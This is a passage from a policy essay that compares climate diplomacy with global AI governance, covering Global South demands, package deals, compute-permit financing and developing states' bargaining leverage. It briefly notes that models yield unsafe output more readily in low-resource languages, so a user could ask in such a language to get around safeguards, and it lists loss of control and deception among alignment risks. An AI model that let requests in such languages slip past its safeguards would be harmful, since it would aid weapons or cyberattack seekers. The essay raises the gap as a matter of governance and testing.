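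Frontier safety tests seldom include languages like these. A ministry could support adding them and still use medical AI. The United Nations panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and that similar support in English improved outcomes in Kenya.

### What the South's campaigners asked for

In July 2026, just before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes both as networks of developing-country groups concerned with digital rights and justice. In the full text, published by the African policy organisation CIPESA (2026), the networks complain that international declarations have "consistently ignored and underplayed" harms to human rights, democracy, the environment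 and marginalised people.

The statement asks governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle behind the climate treaty's lists of countries, to cooperation on AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum had already proposed this in May. Its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls the principle a "ground norm" and justifies it by citing the lasting damage the digital economy has done to the South.

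In climate policy, the principle affects both who must cut emissions and who must pay. The joint statement applies it mainly to payment. It argues that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property have moved wealth from South to North, and that global commitments should now fund AI infrastructure and models under local leadership. It does not propose different limits on AI development for different countries. It also lacks a measure of each country's contribution to the problem, like the one AOSIS offered in 1991 using carbon dioxide and national income. Without such a measure, the principle establishes that some countries owe more than others but not how much each owes.

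Other demands aim to prevent harm. The two networks want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights, including spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and software that recognises people's faces or bodies at a distance. They also want a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations, and they invoke the precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues use to argue for action against extinction. In climate terms, a moratorium is closer to mitigation than to compensation. Counting present harms is therefore compatible with prevention, although the networks would ban uses of AI, while the Bletchley agenda would restrict dangerous models.

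The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a milder appeal. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and makes seven requests, mostly about data, finance, skills and technology. One is that developing countries help to set AI standards, approaches to safety and methods of evaluation. That would be an inexpensive way to address failures like the Tigrinya translations, since testers from Ethiopia would probably check Ethiopian languages. The statement also mentions AI's unequal effects on workers and proposes training and a "just transition" in response, but it doesn't say who should provide them.

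### The island states' complaint

Small island states spent years arguing that a climate regime focused on emissions did too little for people climate change was already harming. Some critics of the AI safety agenda make the same comparison. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel transcript, includes a speech by Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student who spoke for Oceania. He described Pacific nations caught between rising seas and data centres' demands on water and power. He said others think AI safety means controlling future systems, but "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage."

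The two complaints are similar. Sea-level rise and salt in groundwater cause damage gradually, so a regime that covered only sudden disasters would miss them. It would also miss deepfakes made one at a time. A cyclone of a given strength does more harm where houses are weak and hospitals are few, just as a mistranslation does more harm where nobody can correct it. In both cases the people affected had little part in the decisions that put them at risk.

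The AI critics have one advantage over AOSIS in 1991, which is that they can point to harms that have already occurred. Kenyan moderators are in court, and the United Nations panel has counted the deepfakes. When AOSIS proposed its insurance pool, it expected decades to pass before anyone could make a claim.

The islands had a different advantage, because the greenhouse gases that cause the damage they suffer today would also cause any later climate catastrophe. Cutting emissions slightly reduces the risk of both the next flood and an ice sheet collapse. The islands could therefore ask for money without weakening the case for cutting emissions, and every new disaster strengthened both demands.

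### Whether the AI harms share a cause

The harms in this debate do not obviously share a cause of that kind. A translation system that confuses antibiotics with insecticide was trained on too little medical Tigrinya. A system that escapes human control would have to be highly capable and pursue the wrong goals, so fixing one problem would not fix the other.

| Harm | What would reduce it | What limits on frontier models would do |
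|---|---|---|
| Trauma and unpaid standby among data workers | Labour law and better contracts | Little, unless demand for labelling fell, which would also cost jobs |
| Sexualised deepfakes of children | Action against the apps and the people who use them | Little, because the apps exist and offenders can adapt open models |
| Mistranslated medical instructions | Tests in the patient's language, and human interpreters | Nothing for existing tools, and they might delay better ones |
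| Loss of control over AI | Reliable ways to control AI, and restrictions until they exist | This is one of their main purposes |

The third row is the most awkward for anyone who wants to merge the two agendas. If Gemini translates better than weaker systems because it is more capable, then slowing frontier AI development could leave Fulfulde speakers with bad translations for longer. Island states faced no such conflict over climate, because cutting emissions would not make their floods worse.

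Defenders of a broad agenda can reply that these problems share an institutional cause. The United Nations panel lists bias, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control together as alignment risks, meaning cases where a system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. It also finds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data the companies choose to share. An independent inspector with the power to demand access could check both whether a model helps with biological weapons and how well it handles medical Tigrinya. Google, which makes the translator in the Ethiopian study, and Meta, which the Kenyan moderators are suing, both build frontier models.

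Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Geneva meeting missed this connection. They say neither the Dialogue nor the panel's report did enough to identify the companies and governments behind the harms discussed. They recommend mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and enforceable limits for both frontier companies and governments.

The reply is convincing about oversight but less so about the treaty as a whole. An oil company may be responsible for both a tanker spill and a share of global warming, and weak regulation may explain both. Governments still deal with spills and emissions under separate agreements because they require different remedies, such as double hulls for spills and carbon targets for emissions. Orembo's own argument also limits the reply. If deployment risks come from how a system interacts with local institutions,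 stricter supervision of the developer can remove only some of them. Her main proposal is therefore a regional safety institute under the African Union that would test imported systems in African conditions.

The two sets of risks overlap in the case of language. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack could therefore try asking in one of those languages. Jam Kraprayoon, who spoke about Southeast Asia on the Brookings panel, wanted developers to adapt their safeguards to local languages for this reason. Testing models in Tigrinya or Khmer would protect patients and also close a gap in safeguards that matters to people who worry only about catastrophe.

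### Disagreement within the Global South

Researchers from developing countries do not all rank present harms above frontier risks. Kraprayoon chose to discuss how frontier AI could strengthen criminals, including the scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia that already involve hundreds of thousands of people. Speaking about Africa, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems. She included current risks that could grow, so under her definition a present harm can be an early version of a larger one.

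Governments differ more sharply from the campaigners. In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the bloc that won the loss-and-damage fund. Uruguay described AI as a development issue in almost the same words as the South Centre, and asked above all for capacity-building, supported by voluntary finance. Near the end of the statement, it called transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential" and said countries would need help putting them into practice. It did not mention data workers, a moratorium or common but differentiated responsibilities.

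Aneja and Gupta criticise a belief they found throughout the UN process, that more access to AI is good in itself. They point out that the Dialogue put its sessions on opportunities and access ahead of those on safety and human rights. A finance minister might reasonably answer that a country with few computers and no AI industry has more to lose from being left out than from biased software. The two positions conflict in practice when the quickest way to gain access is to let a company in on its own terms.

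An essay by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, describes how India has advertised itself as the "use case capital" of the world, while Rwanda and Nigeria have offered themselves as places where companies can expand. The essay also reports that algorithms controlling access to welfare in India have cut people off from benefits with little accountability. In such cases, the government that would negotiate on the victims' behalf also installed the software, so it has little reason to ask for a treaty that counts the harm.

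The loss-and-damage campaign had fewer conflicts of this kind. Vanuatu's government made the first proposal, and governments later walked out of meetings over the issue. On AI, campaign groups and researchers have made most of the case for counting present harms, but only governments can include those harms in a treaty.

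## The case for a package deal, and the leverage developing states have to get one

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for help with using AI, while people who fear a catastrophe want limits on the most powerful systems. A package deal would combine the two and make each conditional on the other. Developing states would accept and help enforce controls on frontier AI, and in return richer states would pay for capacity-building and give them a say in the rules.

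Governments have struck bargains like this before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up nuclear weapons but kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Similarly, under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on the money and technology that developed countries provide.

Governments have asked for both AI safety measures and support for countries that need it, but they haven't made either a condition of the other. The latest example is the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs),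 the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres asked governments to agree on a risk management framework within a year. It would include support for countries that need help applying it, according to the UN's report, carried by allAfrica (2026).

Some campaigners against AI catastrophe are comfortable with a package deal. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published after that September's UN speeches, welcomed calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

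### A seat at the table and a roadmap

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British research organisation GovAI published an early argument for bringing developing states into the talks, Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. Adan accepts that small groups agree faster, that only a few countries produce frontier models, and that a small group's rules can spread later. More than 130 countries, for example, eventually joined a minimum corporate tax plan that began in the OECD and the G20.

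Her main reply is that AI capabilities spread too. Biological design tools, for instance, need comparatively little computing power, and one country that failed to stop publication of a dangerous one could put everyone at risk. A regime that leaves most countries out will therefore probably fail unless it expands, and states that had no part in writing it may not want to join. Adan thinks such mistrust helped to sink two agreements led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She also warns that China would court the states that Western governments ignored.

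Adan asks for participation and does not propose trading money for limits. Her argument gives frontier states a reason to bargain but does not specify the terms. The minimum tax also suggests that outsiders sometimes adopt rules they did not write, at least when staying out would cost them money.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) go further in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They want the UN Global Dialogue to produce a single roadmap with six annexes on managing AI's risks, distributing its rewards and aligning national rules. One annex would set common tests and disclosure thresholds for frontier models. Another would link regional computing hubs, shared computing power and data in many languages with "a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism".

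Putting both in one document would make it harder for governments to adopt the tests and neglect access. But because contributions to the trust fund would be voluntary, a rich country could accept every annex and still pay nothing. Camelli and de Mooij argue that climate work advanced only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into a single framework. The climate convention put emissions, adaptation and finance into one treaty in 1992, but developing states waited another thirty years for a loss and damage fund. The Global Dialogue also has no power to negotiate, so governments would have to take the roadmap elsewhere to give it legal force.

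### The UN's $3 billion fund

The best-known funding proposal is a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in September 2024. Governments then asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), which he delivered in July 2025. He announced the $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026. *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026) describes the sum as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

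The fund was still a proposal in late 2026. In July the South Centre was asking governments to establish it, and in November the UN's report from Bridgetown described it as Guterres's proposal. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity but did not commit any of them to pay.

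Guterres wants the fund to provide skills, data, affordable computing power and what he calls inclusive ecosystems. His report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and little usable data. Returns there are often too low to attract private investors, so the report suggests using taxes, philanthropy or aid to pay for a small amount of local computing and some cloud services. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

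Three billion dollars would be more than three times what governments have pledged to the loss-and-damage fund. Divided equally among 150 countries, it would come to $20 million each, the same as that fund's largest start-up grant. That could pay to train officials and rent computing power, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of building an AI industry. In the UN report, "financing" includes loans, guarantees and equity as well as grants, so some countries might have to repay what they received.

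### Money from compute permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes raising the money from the frontier controls themselves. He bases the proposal on the EU's carbon market, which caps total emissions and makes polluters hold tradable permits. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits to use it. Cloud companies already measure and bill for computing power, whereas judging what a model can do is more subjective.

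The number of permits a developer needed would depend partly on how safe independent evaluators considered its work:

Permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no figures, but suppose two companies each plan a run of 100 units. Evaluators find strong safeguards at the first company and give it a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. They find weak safeguards at the second and give it a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the second company pays $70 million more than the first. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and evaluation centres in countries that lack them.

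This comes closer to a true package than the UN fund does, because without a cap there would be no revenue. But the revenue would depend on the price of permits. If developers improved their safeguards, they would need fewer permits, the price would probably fall, and evaluators abroad would get less money. The Adaptation Fund had a similar problem when the price of carbon credits collapsed. The governments that ran the auctions, most likely those of the United States and China, would also have to agree to send the proceeds abroad. Christoph does not say how much they should send or who would decide.

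He also acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up a training run to stay below the threshold. The EU carbon market also started with too many permits, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

### What each side would give and receive

Taken together, the proposals imply roughly this exchange:

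| Party | Would give | Would receive |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Money, computing power and a share in writing the rules | Help in detecting dangerous training and misuse abroad, and wider acceptance of the limits |
| Frontier companies | Permit payments, and access for outside evaluators | Open markets and fewer conflicting national rules |
| Developing states | Laws against unsafe development, inspections and police cooperation | Skills, data, computing power and the means to test models |

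Almost all the money would go to widening access to AI. A pool of GPUs in the Caribbean could help a Barbadian start-up, but not a Barbadian bank that an AI agent had hacked. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at Bridgetown that the company behind such an agent should have to pay. None of the proposals includes such a requirement, or any help for Kenyan moderators with post-traumatic stress.

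Christoph's auditors would do more about harm, because they might catch a mistranslated prescription before a hospital used the software. The UN's scientific panel supported similar work in a brief it published the day before the summit, encouraging countries to test AI in their own languages. In climate terms, this testing is adaptation, but nothing in the package corresponds to loss and damage. A government that accepted the package as a full settlement would therefore be giving up claims about harm in exchange for help with access.

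The two halves would also be hard to link. A law against dangerous training runs can stay in force indefinitely, but a fund needs new money every few years, and rich countries have yet to pay much of what they pledged for climate damage. Developing states could protect themselves with a clause like Article 4.7 and suspend their commitments if the money stopped. But frontier states would gain little security from controls that lapsed whenever a parliament cut its aid budget.

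### Why developing states had leverage over climate

The UNFCCC's members never agreed on voting rules, so they make almost all decisions by consensus. A large bloc can therefore hold up what rich countries want from a conference until it gets something in return. The G77 and China, with 134 members, stayed united in 2022 and won the loss-and-damage fund.

The poorest members of the bloc also had a strong moral claim, because they were suffering from a problem they had done almost nothing to cause. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, cite a UN estimate that the least developed countries produced about 1.1% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2019.

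A promise to cut emissions is worth little to other countries, though, if the country making it emits very little. India's promise was worth more at the 2015 Paris conference, because India was the world's third-largest emitter and planned to keep burning coal to reduce poverty. Prime Minister Narendra Modi demanded that rich countries make the deepest cuts and leave developing ones room to grow. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement calls on developed countries to lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

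Abungu and colleagues credit this result largely to the story that India and its allies told about development and fairness. India's emissions probably mattered at least as much, because an agreement without India would have left out a large and growing share of global emissions. Developing states could combine the small islands' moral claim with the large economies' bargaining power by negotiating as one bloc.

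### A frontier agreement could go ahead without them

Most developing states have nothing comparable to withhold in negotiations over AI. Camelli and de Mooij report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. India has at least five AI computing hubs, while more than 150 countries have none. If Nepal refused to sign a treaty on frontier training runs, the treaty would still cover just as many runs.

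AI companies and the US government have already reached their own agreement. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 where the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that also carries President Trump's signature. The commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen, a critic of the deal, writes that governments in the Global South watched without taking part. The commitment is much weaker than a treaty, but it shows how few people are needed to make an agreement.

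UN members can do little to change this by voting. The G77 has more than two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, enough to pass any resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states on such matters. The Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution. allAfrica quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, and that technical work among other countries, such as compatible incident reports and shared terms for risk, is likely to achieve more.

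Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. But even Britain, a rich country that will hold the G20 presidency, needs the support of the two leading powers to secure guardrails against loss of control, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

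| Source of leverage | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking decisions | Strong, because the COP works by consensus | Weak, because the United States and China can agree elsewhere |
| Numbers | A bloc of 134 that can stop a deal | The same bloc, with the votes to pass resolutions but not to enforce them |
| Moral standing | Tiny emissions and visible damage | Real harms, but with several different causes |
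| Cooperation others need | Emission cuts in India, China and other large economies | Little at present, more if capable models become cheap |

### What the apparent bystanders could do

Abungu and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that developing states can influence the development of dangerous AI. They identify ways that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could do this, mostly by helping or hindering regulation.

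Hosting data centres can give developing states leverage. A host government could require reports of large training runs, carry out random inspections and make operators check who their customers are. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, the fastest of which ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies had tended to train their models close to home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa. But they expect some training to move abroad, because it does not have to take place near users and because laws on national data may force companies to do some of it there.

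Control over a site gives a host country leverage only if the company cannot easily go elsewhere. Abungu and colleagues themselves say that governments in the Global South are often desperate for investment and likely to offer large incentives. If Brazil inspected data centres and its neighbours did not, a company might build its next one in a neighbouring country. To prevent this, several host countries would have to adopt the same rules, which is harder when they are competing for the same data centres.

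Labelling work gives governments even less leverage. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models more helpful and less harmful. Workers compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Some of this work takes place in Kenya, Uganda and India, and the contractor Sama reportedly paid Kenyan labellers $13 to $16 a day.

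Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages, more psychological support and higher taxes on the industry, partly to make dangerous models more expensive to build. They also propose using aid and loan conditions to persuade reluctant governments, which would be a small package deal. Better pay is good in itself, but it could backfire as a safety measure. They call human feedback arguably the best alignment method yet found, and a company facing higher costs might buy less of it and release the model anyway. It might also hire elsewhere or replace human feedback with AI feedback, as developers were already trying to do in 2023.

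Their argument about open models is stronger. A new method had cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so a developer could do it on a single GPU. Some early copies of leading chatbots had the originals' confident style but not their knowledge, though better training data produced stronger copies. If a company published the weights of a highly capable model, people in many countries could make it more dangerous. The paper recommends that governments require developers who adapt the most advanced models to assess the risks.

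Abungu and colleagues also describe how developing states changed global rules on drug patents. The 1994 TRIPS trade agreement required all countries to protect these patents for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health should come first. In 2001, World Trade Organization members meeting in Doha confirmed that governments could license cheap copies of drugs without the patent holder's consent. In 2003, they let countries without drug factories import such copies.

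The Doha campaign is encouraging for developing states, but it resembles the climate talks more than it does negotiations over AI. The World Trade Organization works by consensus, so developing countries could block the new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted to launch at the same meeting. Some developing countries could also make the drugs themselves instead of buying them from the patent holders.

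### Minerals, markets and the threat to host

Some developing countries mine metals that go into chips, cables and batteries, and could restrict exports. But the same metals go into cars and phones, so an embargo would hurt many buyers outside frontier AI. AI companies spend far more on chips and electricity than on raw metal, so they could probably outbid those buyers. Mineral-producing countries would find their minerals more useful for winning investment in local refineries than for changing an AI treaty.

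Access to markets is a better lever, at least for large countries. Mottley wants governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a frontier company could stop selling there without losing much. India could impose terms by itself, and smaller states might do so by buying together. The South Centre would have developing countries bargain with their national data too, treating it as a sovereign resource that they control.

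The most disruptive option would be to host AI development that other countries had banned. Abungu and colleagues worry that this could happen without any deliberate threat. If governments believed that highly capable AI was essential for growth, they might oppose strict international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract developers. This might give them leverage, because frontier states would pay to close the loophole.

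However, few countries could make this threat. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of companies control their production. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could try to cut off supplies to any country that offered a refuge. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues thought a ban on chip sales to countries like India was unlikely, but an open threat to break a safety treaty would make a ban more likely. Paying potential hosts would also send the money to the wrong places, because it would go to countries like India or Singapore that could make a credible threat, and not to those like Nepal and Barbados that could not.

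### China's double position

China could do more than any other country to get developing states a package deal. In climate talks it counts as a developing country and negotiates alongside the G77. It is also one of the two countries, with the United States, that a treaty on frontier AI cannot do without. If China refused to sign unless the treaty included money and computing power for developing states, the United States would have to take the demand seriously, though it could ignore the same demand from a small state such as Barbados.

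Chinese official writing already criticises exclusive clubs and calls for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. In July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting, Guterres joined President Xi Jinping and other leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports his warning there that AI could widen global inequality unless countries cooperated.

China also has reasons not to make the demand. If contributions followed each country's share of frontier AI, China would pay the second-largest amount. It can seek influence more cheaply through its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and through Chinese companies' open-weight models. Chatham House describes these models as the main alternative to proprietary American systems for countries that build neither kind. A strict frontier treaty might limit the release of open-weight models, and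 China would lose part of what it offers the South.

In 1992 China helped lead the G77 to soften its demands so that the United States would join the climate treaty. If China decided that it urgently needed an agreement with Washington on loss of control over AI, it might again put a deal between the large powers ahead of developing countries' demands.

Rivalry between the United States and China gives developing states some leverage, since each power wants partners and customers. Adan cites this rivalry as a reason for Western governments to include developing states. But a package deal also requires the two powers to agree on limits for frontier AI, and if they cooperated that much, they might have less reason to compete for other states' support.

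### When outsiders would become necessary

Developing states would have more leverage if dangerous capabilities became cheap. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report by the UN advisory body that proposed the capacity-building fund, argues that AI regimes must span the globe to prevent a "race to the bottom" and to detect incidents. That is an exaggeration while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, but it would be much closer to the truth if a small team anywhere could adapt a published model to design a pathogen.

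At that point, frontier states would need almost every country, Barbados and Nepal as well as India, to have police who could find the team, courts that could convict it and laboratories that checked orders for genetic material. Many of these countries could not do this without training and money, so capacity-building would directly serve the treaty's main purpose. Moving frontier training to data centres in the Global South would also increase leverage, but only for the host countries.

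The difficulty is that developing states have the least to offer now, when limits on a few companies could still cover most of the frontier. They would have more to offer once capable models had spread, but by then limits on those companies would prevent less, and much of what developing states could supply would be adaptation.

The Montreal Protocol suggests a way round this. In 1987 it set binding limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then made mostly in industrialised countries. China and India used little of these chemicals but could have used far more as they grew richer, and they held out for financial help. In 1990 governments agreed on a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, and both countries later joined.

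An AI treaty could likewise start with the United States and China and promise money to other states as their cooperation became necessary. The ozone negotiators could offer substitutes that did much the same job as the banned chemicals. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be supervised access to a safe model, which would satisfy a health ministry more easily than a government that wanted to build its own model. AI negotiators would also have less time, because the cost of a given AI capability can fall very quickly.

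## Whether adaptation and compensation weaken prevention

A package deal would fund training, defence and perhaps compensation for damage through a treaty whose main purpose is to limit frontier AI. One worry is that people will do less to prevent a danger if they feel protected against it or expect to be compensated for it. Environmentalists had the same worry about climate adaptation in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested it.

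### The fear of excusing emissions

Economists call this effect moral hazard, a term from insurance. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. Many environmentalists feared that voters who expected sea walls to protect them would see less need to give up coal, so they treated adaptation as almost taboo. Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. In *The Future* (2013), he wrote that he had been wrong and that governments had a duty to pursue both adaptation and emissions cuts.

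Adaptation could also strengthen support for prevention. Someone who reads about a planned sea wall may realise that flooding threatens their own street, and become keener on cutting emissions. Psychologists call this risk salience.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both predictions with mock news articles. In their first experiment, one group read that an irrigation technology improved efficiency, another that it cut emissions and a third that it protected farms from drought. Political moderates in the drought group gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other two groups, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment found that reading about adaptation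 lowered support for mitigation.

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, also checked what people did afterwards. They recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers and showed some of them one of two videos about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One video presented the crops as a way to reduce emissions, and the other as protection against a changing climate. A control group saw no video. The adaptation video raised support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the mitigation video had no significant effect. But when the researchers looked up who had applied for the government's cover-crop subsidy that year, neither video had made a difference.

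Earlier experiments that Byfuglien and colleagues review had broadly similar results. Evans and colleagues found in 2014 that people who had first answered questions about rising seas and local defences were more willing to reduce their own emissions. In 2021 Urban and colleagues reported five experiments in four countries. In two of the experiments, thinking first about adaptation improved attitudes to mitigation.

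The cost of adaptation may be part of the reason it can strengthen support for mitigation, since people who see the bill may well decide that prevention is cheaper. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* describes an experiment in which 2,000 Americans read an invented article about a petrol tax, to test whether information on the cost of adaptation changed their support for the tax. Byfuglien and colleagues count this experiment among the evidence for a strengthening effect. Miami, for example, is spending $400 million to $500 million on adaptation, partly to raise streets that often flood, according to The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*.

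*The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, which reports three experiments with 1,500 Chinese university students, states by contrast that attention to adaptation, especially to green technology, makes people less willing to mitigate. Its experiments tested whether different kinds of message could counter that effect. The results from America and Norway do not support its premise, though students who read about green technology may react differently from farmers who read about drought.

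Surveys are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) questioned two groups of Europeans, of 616 and 309 people, and found that those who favoured mitigation usually favoured adaptation too. This may only be because some people worry more about the climate than others.

Overall, moral hazard among the public looks like a small problem or none at all, but the experiments cannot rule it out among governments. A citizen can support both a sea wall and a wind farm at no cost, while a finance minister may have money for only one. Governments also negotiate with opponents who have their own reasons to bring up adaptation.

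### Payment for unsold oil

Oil exporters were such opponents. They relied on Article 4.8 of the climate convention, which covers harm from climate policies (negotiators call this the impact of response measures) as well as harm from climate change. Its list of countries with special needs includes both small islands and countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia could therefore ask for help because its customers might buy less oil, under the same paragraph that Tuvalu could use to ask for help with rising seas.

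Article 3.14 of the Kyoto Protocol kept the two claims together by requiring the parties to consider funding and insurance for both kinds of harm. The clause that AOSIS used to ask for an insurance mechanism therefore also helped the exporters. Saudi Arabia and other members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC insisted that talks on the two subjects advance at the same pace. The exporters could delay the adaptation decisions that poor countries wanted until they got something on lost revenue. Rich countries had no intention of compensating oil producers, so decisions on adaptation were delayed too.

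At Marrakesh in 2001, the exporters got governments to add help with economic diversification to the purposes of one of the new funds, but donors preferred to pay for the fund's other work. In 2010, governments gave adaptation its own framework at Cancún and moved response measures to a separate forum. Talks on that forum ended without agreement at COP31, as Chatterjee and Kung report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026).

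The oil exporters' claim for compensation would have made prevention more expensive. Suppose a cut in oil use saves the importing countries $100 in climate damage, costs them $50 and costs the exporters $60 in lost profit. The importers would gain $50 if they paid only for the cut. If they also had to compensate the exporters, they would lose $10 and might decide against the cut.

This is the best climate evidence that a wider agenda can cause delay, though it delayed adaptation at least as much as emission cuts. The claim also had some basis, since some economies do depend on oil. CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) cites a forecast that Saudi Arabia's economy would shrink by 3.3% under pressure from war, which made the country rely even more on oil.

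AI talks could attract similar claims. A country that had built power stations for data centres might ask for compensation if a treaty limited large training runs. If negotiators dealt with that request in the same paragraph as funding for hospitals' cyber defences, that country could delay the hospitals' funding.

### The collapse of the Antalya Pact

By 2026 Saudi Arabia no longer needed to use adaptation to slow the talks. At COP31 it opposed language on fossil fuels directly. The conference closed more than 49 hours late without adopting the proposed Antalya Pact or any other cover decision, an overall political statement that a COP adopts alongside its decisions on particular subjects. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, blamed "unbridgeable red lines", according to Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

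allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports that the first draft mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, which governments had agreed to at COP28. The mention was gone by 19 November, when Arab News' *COP31 draft climate deal removes mention of fossil fuels* (2026) reported on a new version. The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid emission cuts. According to Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026), it also called for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035 and for a large expansion of carbon capture, but still did not mention the transition.

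The EU and its allies blamed the oil producers. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, said "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters report, supports much of this. Negotiators from several continents said Saudi Arabia would not accept any mention of fossil fuels and had far better access to the conference presidency than small islands did. The presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. The report also describes the EU as increasingly inflexible, and several negotiators thought the lack of active American diplomacy had strengthened Saudi Arabia's position.

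Chatterjee and Kung, who wrote for Third World Network and relied partly on unnamed sources, blame the EU. They say many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance, but the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition. In their account, this demand was finally more than those countries could accept.

The 54-member African Group gave a third explanation, that rich countries had not paid what they promised. The draft included a promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but no baseline or sum, and negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. Jen Iris Allan, who watched the closing session, describes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) how this argument got lost. The president interrupted Ghana's environment minister about a minute into the group's statement. Later, while the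 Arab Group was speaking, EU delegates left the hall to give their version to the press.

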